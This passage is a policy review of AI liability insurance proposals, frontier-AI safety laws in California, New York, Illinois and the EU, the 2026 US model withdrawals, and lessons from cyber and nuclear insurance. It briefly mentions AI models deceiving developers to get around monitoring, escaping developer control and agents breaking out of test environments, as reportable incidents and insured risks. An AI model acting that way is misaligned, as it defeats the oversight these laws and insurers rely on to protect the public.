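Some proponents favor an insurance requirement limited to a few frontier developers and to specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the policy could not exclude the catastrophes named in the law. Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks. The insurer would need a strong rating for its ability to pay claims, such as an A from AM Best.

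Trout chose a sum that he thinks ordinary insurers won't offer. After talking to people in the industry, he estimates that a few insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. At typical cyber insurance rates (0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit), the same cover would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. He expects that insurers won't sell AI catastrophe cover much above $500 million.

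The state would then have to get a new insurer set up, because Trout doesn't want a shortage of insurance to halt AI development. He would have it encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, as nuclear power companies did. If they didn't, the government could set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurance companies have to join. Trout uses the pool as a threat, since it would charge developers more than a mutual would. He thinks it would also invest less in preventing accidents, but he still calls it an excellent second best.

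Either institution would probably be the only insurer of its kind, with staff working solely on AI catastrophes. Developers could lend engineers to a mutual, which would ease insurers' shortage of AI expertise.

But $2 billion of cover is too little to make Calder halve its 1 per cent yearly chance of a $100 billion accident. The precaution costs $300 million a year and would save Calder only $110 million. The other members of a mutual might insist on it. Suppose five developers like Calder own the mutual, and an accident at any one of them would cost each of the others $15 billion in lost sales and new restrictions. If all five took the precaution, each would pay $300 million a year and save $410 million: $110 million from halving its own chance of an accident, and $300 million because accidents at the other four would be half as likely. None would take the precaution alone, so they would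 have good reason to make it a condition of membership.

The result depends on the $15 billion, an invented figure. If an accident at one developer sent customers to the others, the members would have much less reason to police each other. A mutual could also be tempted to charge its owners too little. Trout relies on the credit rating to prevent that, because a mutual that cut its prices too far could lose the rating it needed to satisfy the mandate.

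He would also accept a legal limit on how much a developer owes, since that would make the cover cheaper. He thinks a high enough limit would do little harm, because once potential damages are very large, raising them further barely changes developers' and insurers' safety efforts. That may be true if the best precautions are cheap, but it is false for Calder, where raising the cover from $2 billion to $80 billion makes the $300 million precaution worth buying.

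Trout also makes the more modest argument that insurers that can't tell which developer has the better safeguards can still charge according to how widely a company deploys its AI and in which industries. Bexley's $15 million premium for 500 million tasks comes to 3 cents a task. If Bexley doubled the number of tasks, it would owe about $15 million more, even if the insurer had learned nothing new about its safeguards. The charge wouldn't improve the agent, but it would give Bexley a reason to use it less for tasks with tiny benefits. Trout thinks this matters because competition probably leads companies to deploy AI too fast and too widely.

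Insurers can't charge for a danger that nobody has thought of. Trout's review of past catastrophes found that insurers price a risk fairly well once they have recognised it, even if they know little about its probability. The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long business closures during the pandemic caught them unprepared. Trout therefore suggests that the mandate require insurers, perhaps together with the government, to search regularly for new threats. In a short version of his argument, written for the think tank LawAI, he agrees with sceptics such as Schwarcz and Wolff that insurance will reduce harm only if many conditions are met.

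### Insurers as verifiers

Trout's mandate would probably create a monopoly, whereas *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that insurers compete. Weil offers this as an alternative to independent verification organisations, which he expects to be lenient because the developers they check would choose and pay them. A developer would also choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims.

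Under Weil's plan, the state would require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Insurers could hire the same specialists a verifier would, or pay an outside firm to do the evaluation. They would base premiums on what they can observe before any accident, such as how much computing power went into training a model, how it performed in safety tests and how widely the developer has released it. They would charge more when the evidence was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine.

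The policy would cover the developer, rather than a particular model, for a year. It would include ordinary updates as long as the model's abilities stayed within the range the insurer had evaluated. After a big change, such as a new frontier training run or the discovery of an ability the insurer hadn't tested for, the insurer would have to assess the risk again and could raise the premium or demand new safeguards. Suppose Bexley takes out a policy in January, when customers can reach its model only through Bexley's servers. In June, it decides to publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable hardware would need to run the model. The insurer would have to reassess the risk because Bexley could no longer cut off a criminal who misused the model.

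AIUC wants banks to reassess their AI agents after changes such as a new model, new tools or new permissions. An insurer can apply this idea much more easily if it hears about the change in time. A new release is public, but a developer can begin a training run without telling anyone, so the policy would have to require notice of training runs.

Weil limits his claim to what he calls the insurable layer, the harms that private insurers can afford to pay for. Beyond that layer, insurers are judgment-proof too, meaning they can't pay the full damages. An insurer with $5 billion can lose no more than that in a $100 billion disaster, so it may ignore such a disaster if it is very unlikely. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false assessments. He would also keep public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums don't reflect.

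Making insurers liable for false assessments would help most if the state could enforce the duty before a disaster, because an insurer that had already lost its $5 billion could not pay for its false assessment or the rest of the damage. Officials would also need to know a lot about AI to oversee the extreme risks, although Weil says they could supervise insurers without such knowledge. His plan would spare the government from judging every safeguard, but the government would still need some experts of its own.

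Weil replies that precautions against ordinary losses often prevent catastrophes too. Better security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents would reduce the risk of both. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which weakened safeguards and failed containment played a part. The argument seems convincing for agents that break out of their test environments, since such incidents can produce smaller claims first. It is less convincing for a model that helps someone design a pathogen, because there may be no smaller claims to alert the insurer.

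Weil and Trout also disagree about whether competition leads to accurate prices. Weil argues that it does, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses customers. Trout worries that competing insurers would underprice the risk to win customers. Weil's argument is stronger for frequent, moderate losses, because an insurer soon finds out when its prices are too low, whereas one that underprices a once-a-century disaster may look well run for decades.

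Weil and Trout also have different views of a developer that can't get insurance. If a company has to slow down because its premium is too high, Weil thinks the system is working. Trout fears that insurers might refuse to sell cover at any price, so that even a careful developer would have to stop. Weil's position is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger, but a high price that reflected only insurers' dislike of a new risk would stop useful work too.

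### Larger sums than insurers can pay

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would provide reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against the most extreme events. Stetler draws on American programmes for nuclear accidents, terrorism, crops and floods, and presents the plan as a way to avoid both brittle rules and a licensing system that requires officials to predict which models will be dangerous.

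Stetler's pool would have developers share routine losses and pass extreme ones to the government, whereas Trout's would have them share the cost of catastrophes and leave routine losses to the ordinary market. Developers in Stetler's pool would therefore have less reason to watch each other for the accidents that worry Trout most. Stetler's main answer is that the eligibility rules could change as the technology does. For example, a developer might have to adopt a new safeguard to stay in. That could work well, but someone would have to decide which safeguards to require, and that decision would look much like direct regulation.

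Trout and colleagues also favour a layered scheme, with private insurers and the industry paying first and the government covering the excess, as it does for nuclear power. They suggest that the government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, for instance on whether a model helps people make biological weapons. No private tester could produce those results, so the price of insuring the most dangerous abilities would depend partly on government testing.

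Investors could provide some of the money too. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how a developer could issue a catastrophe bond. Suppose Calder wants $1 billion of protection. Investors put $1 billion into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and Calder pays them, say, $80 million a year. If an event meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe before the bond expires, some or all of the investors' $1 billion goes towards paying for the damage. Otherwise, they get it all back. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this protection a condition of a developer's licence.

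Investors who thought Calder was reckless would demand more than $80 million, so the bond would put a price on danger, as a premium does. But investors would not necessarily send inspectors or require safeguards. If the bond defined catastrophe too narrowly, victims could also get nothing while investors kept their money. And the bond would be a condition of a licence, so the proposal depends on an agency that already decides who may develop frontier AI.

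### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | Who must insure | For what harms | Up to what sum | Who sets the safety terms | What remains for government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Nobody; companies volunteer | Harm caused by AI agents | Whatever the insurer and customer agree | AIUC and the insurers | No new task |
| Trout's broad mandate | Many developers and deployers | A wide range, with exclusions allowed | About $100 million | Competing insurers, or a company's own captive | Checking that companies have cover |
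| Trout's narrow mandate | A few frontier developers | Catastrophes named in the law | About $2 billion or more | A single mutual or compulsory pool | Naming the catastrophes, setting the minimum, barring pure captives and forming the pool if necessary |
| Weil's insurer-verifiers | Frontier developers | Harms that private insurers can afford to pay for | A legal minimum that varies with the circumstances | Competing insurers | Setting the minimum, supervising insurers and overseeing extreme risks |
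| Stetler's three tiers | Frontier developers | Both recurring losses and extreme events | Private cover and an industry pool, then federal reinsurance | Insurers, within the scheme's eligibility rules | Running the scheme and reinsuring extreme losses |

Weil and Arnold's warning about insurance without liability applies to every mandate in the table. Even a $2 billion policy would do little if few claims against the developer could succeed.

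### What has reached a legislature

An early European Parliament resolution favoured compulsory liability insurance for certain operators of high-risk AI systems (Faure and Li, 2022). The resolution wasn't binding, and none of the European proposals on AI liability that Faure and Li discuss had official status when they wrote.

American legislators have shown more interest in verifiers. In July 2026, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification organisations. These organisations would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal officials. Connecticut has passed a law that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five such organisations in a pilot. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. Virginia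 has told a state commission to study the model. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed.

Weil offered compulsory insurance as an alternative to all of these measures. He thinks the FRONTIER Act already includes most of what his plan needs, such as licensed verifiers and federal oversight, so Congress could add insurance by amendment. He also expects the idea to be familiar to legislators, because drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show that they can pay for harm they might cause. But the bill was still pending in July 2026, and the amendment would have to settle whether developers could use insurers they own, known as captives, and whether policies could exclude catastrophes. If it allowed both, the largest developers could comply without any outside insurer examining their most dangerous work.

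## What does the law already require of AI developers directly?

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws aimed at companies that build the most capable AI models, though the New York and Illinois laws take effect only in January 2027. The state laws mostly require developers to write and publish safety plans and report serious incidents. European officials can also take a dangerous model off the market. The US government used its powers over exports to do much the same in June 2026, without an AI statute.

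### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt relied more on liability. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 and convened the working group whose draft report Weil and Arnold later criticised. The group's final report of June 2025 emphasised transparency, and Wiener amended another bill, SB 53, to match it the next month, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that lawmakers left out outside audits and a compulsory "kill switch" for certain AI systems, both of which were in earlier proposals. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

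*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Everyone who trains such a model must publish a short report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Most other duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Bexley, with revenue of $1 billion, would be one of them if it trained a frontier model.

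A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. It covers only catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Nearly all of Bexley's expected claims, at $2 million each, would fall outside the act.

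The developer chooses most of the framework's contents, and no official has to approve the framework or the model. Suppose Bexley promises that two outside teams will test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If it releases a model after only one team has tested it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The same release would have broken no rule if Bexley had promised only one test. Bexley could also weaken the promise before the release, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

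The act fines large developers up to $1 million for each violation, which can be failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, not reporting an incident or breaking their own framework. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the cap as a limit on penalties for major incidents, but causing a disaster isn't in itself a violation, and victims can still sue under other laws. A smaller developer, such as one with revenue of $400 million, must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

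Schwarcz and Wolff still welcome the move from liability to transparency, because mandatory reporting would help insurers and governments learn which safeguards work. They cite early cyber insurance policies, which covered little besides breaches of personal data because state laws made companies report those breaches and insurers had few figures on other attacks. They think the government could have required wider reporting twenty years ago if it hadn't assumed that insurers would collect the data.

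SB 53 will produce much less data than this argument requires. Bexley has to report the theft of its model weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a model deceives Bexley to get around its monitoring, Bexley may have to report it even without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Bexley wouldn't normally have to report an agent that sends a customer's money to the wrong account. The reports may alert officials to an emergency, but they won't supply the accident records that insurers need to price ordinary AI risks.

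The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, along with regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The reports are confidential, and the office's first annual summary of them isn't due until January 2027. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. From 2027, another department must recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions. Changing them could matter a great deal, because a better training method might let a company build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

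### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that became law cut these to $1 million and $3 million and no longer required developers to publish safety plans before releasing a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

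The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California and nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. But developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, while California allows 15 days after discovery. Both states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also creates an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. Developers pay for the office, which can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

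The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties as New York's. Its framework duty and annual audit requirement both begin in January 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material reasonably needed, but it can require the auditor to inspect that material at the developer's offices and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any serious departures from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Even the copy that officials can request may have redactions to protect trade secrets or security.

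An audit like this could catch Bexley skipping a test it had promised to run. It wouldn't necessarily establish whether the promised tests were good enough, and the auditor has no power to delay a release.

New York and Illinois forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists only details such as the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the statement gives officials no safety evidence to approve or reject. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

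Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging "patchwork" of state laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. The text of the laws supports the second view, at least for frontier developers. Much of the wording is identical, so a company that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have done most of what the other two states require.

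### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Companies that build the most advanced models have extra duties. They must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, then assess and mitigate its systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to such things as public health and safety. This goes further than the American state laws, because a company could follow its own published plan to the letter and still fail to mitigate a risk adequately. A code of practice gives more detail on how to comply, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

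These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate violations, order changes or impose fines until August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can seek to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers don't need the office's permission before releasing a model.

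The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue and that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information. For Bexley, 3 per cent would be $30 million, ten times the most that New York or Illinois could charge for a single violation. Calder would be harder to deter because it saves a net $200 million a year by skipping its precaution. A 3 per cent fine would match that saving only if Calder had revenue of about $6.7 billion and the Commission fined it every year. The prospect of losing its European customers might be a stronger deterrent.

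The AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025, and says it still prefers to start with them even though it can now impose fines. The dialogues may lead developers to fix problems quickly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they have. The Commission has also used other laws against AI products. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

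Another part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but six days before the deadline, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), and those built into regulated products have until August 2028. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026, and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

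### The June 2026 withdrawals

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. An essay in Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully create one without a new act of Congress or existing legal authority, which the order doesn't invoke. The essay predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt.

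The Commerce Department stopped a release another way that same month, by using export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to take both models off the market on June 12, and they returned on July 1.

American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the foreigner is in the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls this a strained basis for the action against Anthropic. The department had previously said that potential access alone doesn't count as a release of technology. The government might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

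On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the federal government. It limited the release under pressure from the administration and said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Many commentators concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in all but name. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the GPT-5.6 episode as evidence that the government wasn't just singling out Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model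 Licensing System*, reached the same view. The description seems fair, because a developer that has seen the government pull a rival's best models has a strong reason to seek approval before its next release, even if the order calls the process voluntary.

But a developer can't prepare for this system as it could for an ordinary licence. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but didn't publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details. Without published criteria, Bexley can't know which safeguards would satisfy officials, and the public can't know whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". It also reports that Anthropic thinks the government should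 be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way.

| Regime | Who it covers | Duties before any harm | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Any company offering such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate systemic risks | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall in serious cases |
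| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus registration | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | Only for failure to register or pay the fee |
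| Illinois's act, mostly from January 2027 | As in California | As in New York, plus an annual audit; framework and audit start in 2028 | Private auditors, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | As in New York | Only for failure to register or pay the fee |
| US voluntary framework | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Offer the government access up to 30 days before release | Federal officials | None for declining, on paper | Not formally |
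| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Anthropic's two most advanced models | No published AI safety duties | The Commerce Department | Loss of the right to serve foreign users | Yes, on a disputed legal basis |

The state laws and federal actions apply to developers, not to the banks and hospitals that use Bexley's agent, though those deployers must still obey ordinary banking and medical law. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of how American businesses use AI. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies, and CSIS expects this to matter more than most of the year's AI legislation. That may be right for a business that can't operate without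 insurance. But an exclusion only leaves a hospital to pay for the agent's mistakes itself, without any guidance on using the agent more safely.

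## What happened when insurers policed safety in other industries?

Insurers have spent decades trying to make other dangerous businesses safer, with mixed results. Cyber insurers had little help from the state, and critics say they did little to secure customers' computers. Nuclear insurers have worked alongside a federal agency that can shut down a plant. In Michigan, private insurers replaced a state fund that had covered leaks from underground fuel tanks, and the number of leaks fell faster than in neighbouring states.

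### Cyber insurance and the hopes of 2012

The first cyber policies looked strict. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compared three products from the early 2000s. All three excluded losses if the customer hadn't taken reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade its security. Insurers also refused to pay for files that the customer had failed to back up. The paper argued that insurers could base premiums on a company's investment in security, giving the company a financial reason to invest more.

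Lawsuits over stolen data created much of the demand for cyber insurance. In 2002, after thieves took information about thousands of state employees from a data centre, California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. People who learned that a company had lost their data could now sue it. In 2015 the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying people, according to figures in Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). Insurers first covered the legal costs and later added other losses, such as those from ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays.

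The American government hoped that cyber insurance would improve computer security the way fire insurance had made buildings safer, by leading owners to install sprinklers to get cover. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to make the cyber insurance market grow. Officials and companies believed that insurers could learn from their claims which security tools worked, and then offer discounts to customers who used them. Insurers also renewed policies every year, while the government could take years to pass a regulation. Supporters of AI insurance now make much the same argument.

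### How the hopes failed

The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to make customers more secure. They begin with the lack of data on attacks. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and they kept quiet to avoid lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. Many would still keep quiet. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite a survey in which 71 per cent of security leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland said they might not report a breach. The Geneva Association, which represents the heads of insurance companies, published their paper.

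Even complete records would have gone out of date, because attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defences. In 2019 and 2020, insurers received a huge number of ransomware claims that they hadn't predicted. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. A customer whose premium tripled because of attacks on other companies couldn't tell from the increase which of its own servers to fix.

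Insurers also had trouble telling which customers were secure. Most relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. A company could truthfully answer yes and still have a few old accounts that needed only a password, any one of which could let an attacker in. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, found that insurers' application forms left out many recommended measures, particularly on governance and on recovering from an attack.

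A technical inspection might find the old accounts, but brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep the process quick and unobtrusive. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, which predicted claims reasonably well. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security measures, reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue best predicted whether a company would make a claim. In another of the studies, the size of web-hosting companies explained 71 per cent of the variation in how much criminals abused their networks, and adding dozens of security measurements explained only another 3 per cent. An insurer can therefore stay solvent without knowing much about its customers' security.

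A discount for better security may also be too small to matter. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a company that would have to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit. The company would need ten years of savings to recover that cost, which equals the policy's limit.

Insurers also didn't know which precautions to demand. They commonly required encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication, but had little evidence about which of these prevented the most attacks. Their own claims should have supplied that evidence but often didn't, which Schwarcz and Wolff blame partly on lawyers.

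After a cyberattack, an American company typically calls a hotline run by a law firm, which helps it choose investigators from a list the insurer has approved. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that lawyers came to dominate this work partly because they promised to keep the findings confidential. The company is safer in court if investigators report to the lawyer in person and write nothing down, but the insurer may then never learn, for example, that the attacker got in through an account without multi-factor authentication. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with experts to examine how insurers and lawyers affect these investigations.

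Finally, one attack could hit many customers at once. An insurer can protect itself against hurricanes by selling policies in different regions, but companies everywhere use Windows and Amazon's cloud services. Cyber insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and by excluding some of the worst events, such as attacks by foreign governments or on critical infrastructure.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers helped customers cover the costs of cyberattacks and avoid liability for them, but did little to prevent them. They expect the same of AI insurance, and think that only rules imposed before any harm occurs are likely to significantly change how developers test and protect their systems.

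Governments also played a part in cyber insurers' failure. By 2021, scholars had suggested many ways for governments to help, including a shared database of claims, minimum security standards and compulsory insurance for small businesses. *Insuring Evolving Technology* (Lubin, 2021) found that governments had yet to meaningfully carry out any of these proposals. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks until 2022, ten years after the roundtable. Cyber insurance is therefore better evidence against leaving insurers to work alone than against schemes like Trout's or Weil's, which would legally require developers to buy insurance and disclose more about their risks.

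### Did multi-factor authentication make a difference?

The usual reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that insurers made multi-factor authentication (MFA) normal. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks with making MFA an industry mainstay. When claims rose in late 2020, the insurer Travelers saw a clear correlation between claims and a lack of MFA, according to its account in Insurance Times (2022). Insurers increasingly refused to cover companies without MFA.

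Almost every applicant for cyber insurance now reports using multi-factor authentication (MFA). Secret Double Octopus' *No MFA, No Policy*, a blog post by a company that sells login technology, puts the share at 90 to 100 per cent, citing data from the insurance broker Marsh. The figure comes from answers on application forms, so it doesn't show how many companies use MFA on every account.

Surveys by two security companies also suggest that insurance leads companies to spend more on security. In Sophos's survey, 76 per cent of companies said they had increased their investment to apply for cyber insurance. In Delinea's, about 96 per cent had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Pain and Romanosky cite both surveys as evidence that insurers improve security. But Sophos and Delinea sell security products, so they have an interest in this finding, and buying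 a product doesn't necessarily prevent attacks.

Studies of actual attacks are less favourable. MFA works extremely well for individual accounts, reducing the risk of a break-in by 99 per cent in a study of Microsoft accounts cited by the 2024 review. The best-known figures for whole organisations come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), which compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later insurance claims. Of the eleven measures it tested, MFA had the weakest link with fewer claims. Companies without MFA were 1.44 times as likely to make a claim as companies with it.

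The measure most strongly linked with fewer claims was hardening, which means applying secure settings to servers and other systems and turning off features that an attacker could use. Companies without it were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim. But insurers had put less emphasis on hardening. Marsh McLennan pointed out that the three measures they recommended most often were MFA, tighter control of administrators' accounts, and software that monitors individual computers for attacks. All three had some link with fewer claims.

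The gap between 99 per cent and 1.44 has at least two plausible explanations. Marsh McLennan found that MFA helped a lot only when a company used it everywhere, so accounts left without it may have undone much of the benefit. Large companies may also face more skilful attackers than the average email user does. Either way, an insurer learns less than it might expect by asking applicants whether they have MFA.

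Insurers have since begun to ask better questions. Marsh reports in a later study that companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9 per cent less likely to suffer a breach than companies with weaker versions. For each additional quarter of a company's computers that ran monitoring software, a breach was a further 10 per cent less likely. Insurers can use these findings to ask what kind of MFA a company has and what share of its computers it monitors.

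Some insurers have also learned from their own claims, as officials had hoped in 2012. Coalition found that customers using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. At-Bay found a claim rate of 0.19 per cent among companies using Microsoft's Exchange email system, compared with 0.07 per cent among those using Google's online service. With findings this specific, a company knows what to change. Many insurers now scan customers' systems over the internet for such weaknesses and warn customers during the year, though an outside scan misses most of what happens inside a network.

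These studies don't establish how many attacks insurers have prevented, because they compare companies that have a security measure with companies that don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, companies with MFA were less likely to pay a ransom (69 per cent did, against 81 per cent of those without it), although MFA does nothing to restore locked files. The 2024 review suggests that companies with MFA may manage their security better in general. It also notes that insurers produced most of the evidence but didn't test whether insurance itself worked. Testing that would require comparing companies that an insurer had forced to adopt a measure with similar companies that had faced no such demand.

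Insurers' conditions have probably prevented some attacks, because they pushed companies to adopt a measure that protects accounts very well. Schwarcz and Wolff may therefore be too pessimistic about what cyber insurers can do today. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) says insurers' advice improved as incidents multiplied and the data got a little better. But that improvement took about twenty years and a ransomware crisis. An AI insurer that learned at the same speed would be studying systems that developers had long since replaced.

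A growing insurance market does not show that insurers know how to reduce risk. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did, from a few small policies to a thriving business. That would help companies that want cover, but cyber insurance grew even while insurers had little idea which precautions worked.

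### Nuclear power

Supporters of AI insurance prefer the example of American nuclear power, where insurers have a much larger role. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to be able to pay for harm to the public. Since 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required $500 million of private insurance for each large power plant site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which comes to about $15 billion across roughly 95 reactors. Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that.

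Suppose an accident at one plant causes $5 billion of damage. The plant's insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners split the remaining $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $470 million, in annual instalments, even if all ten had run perfectly. So each owner has a reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

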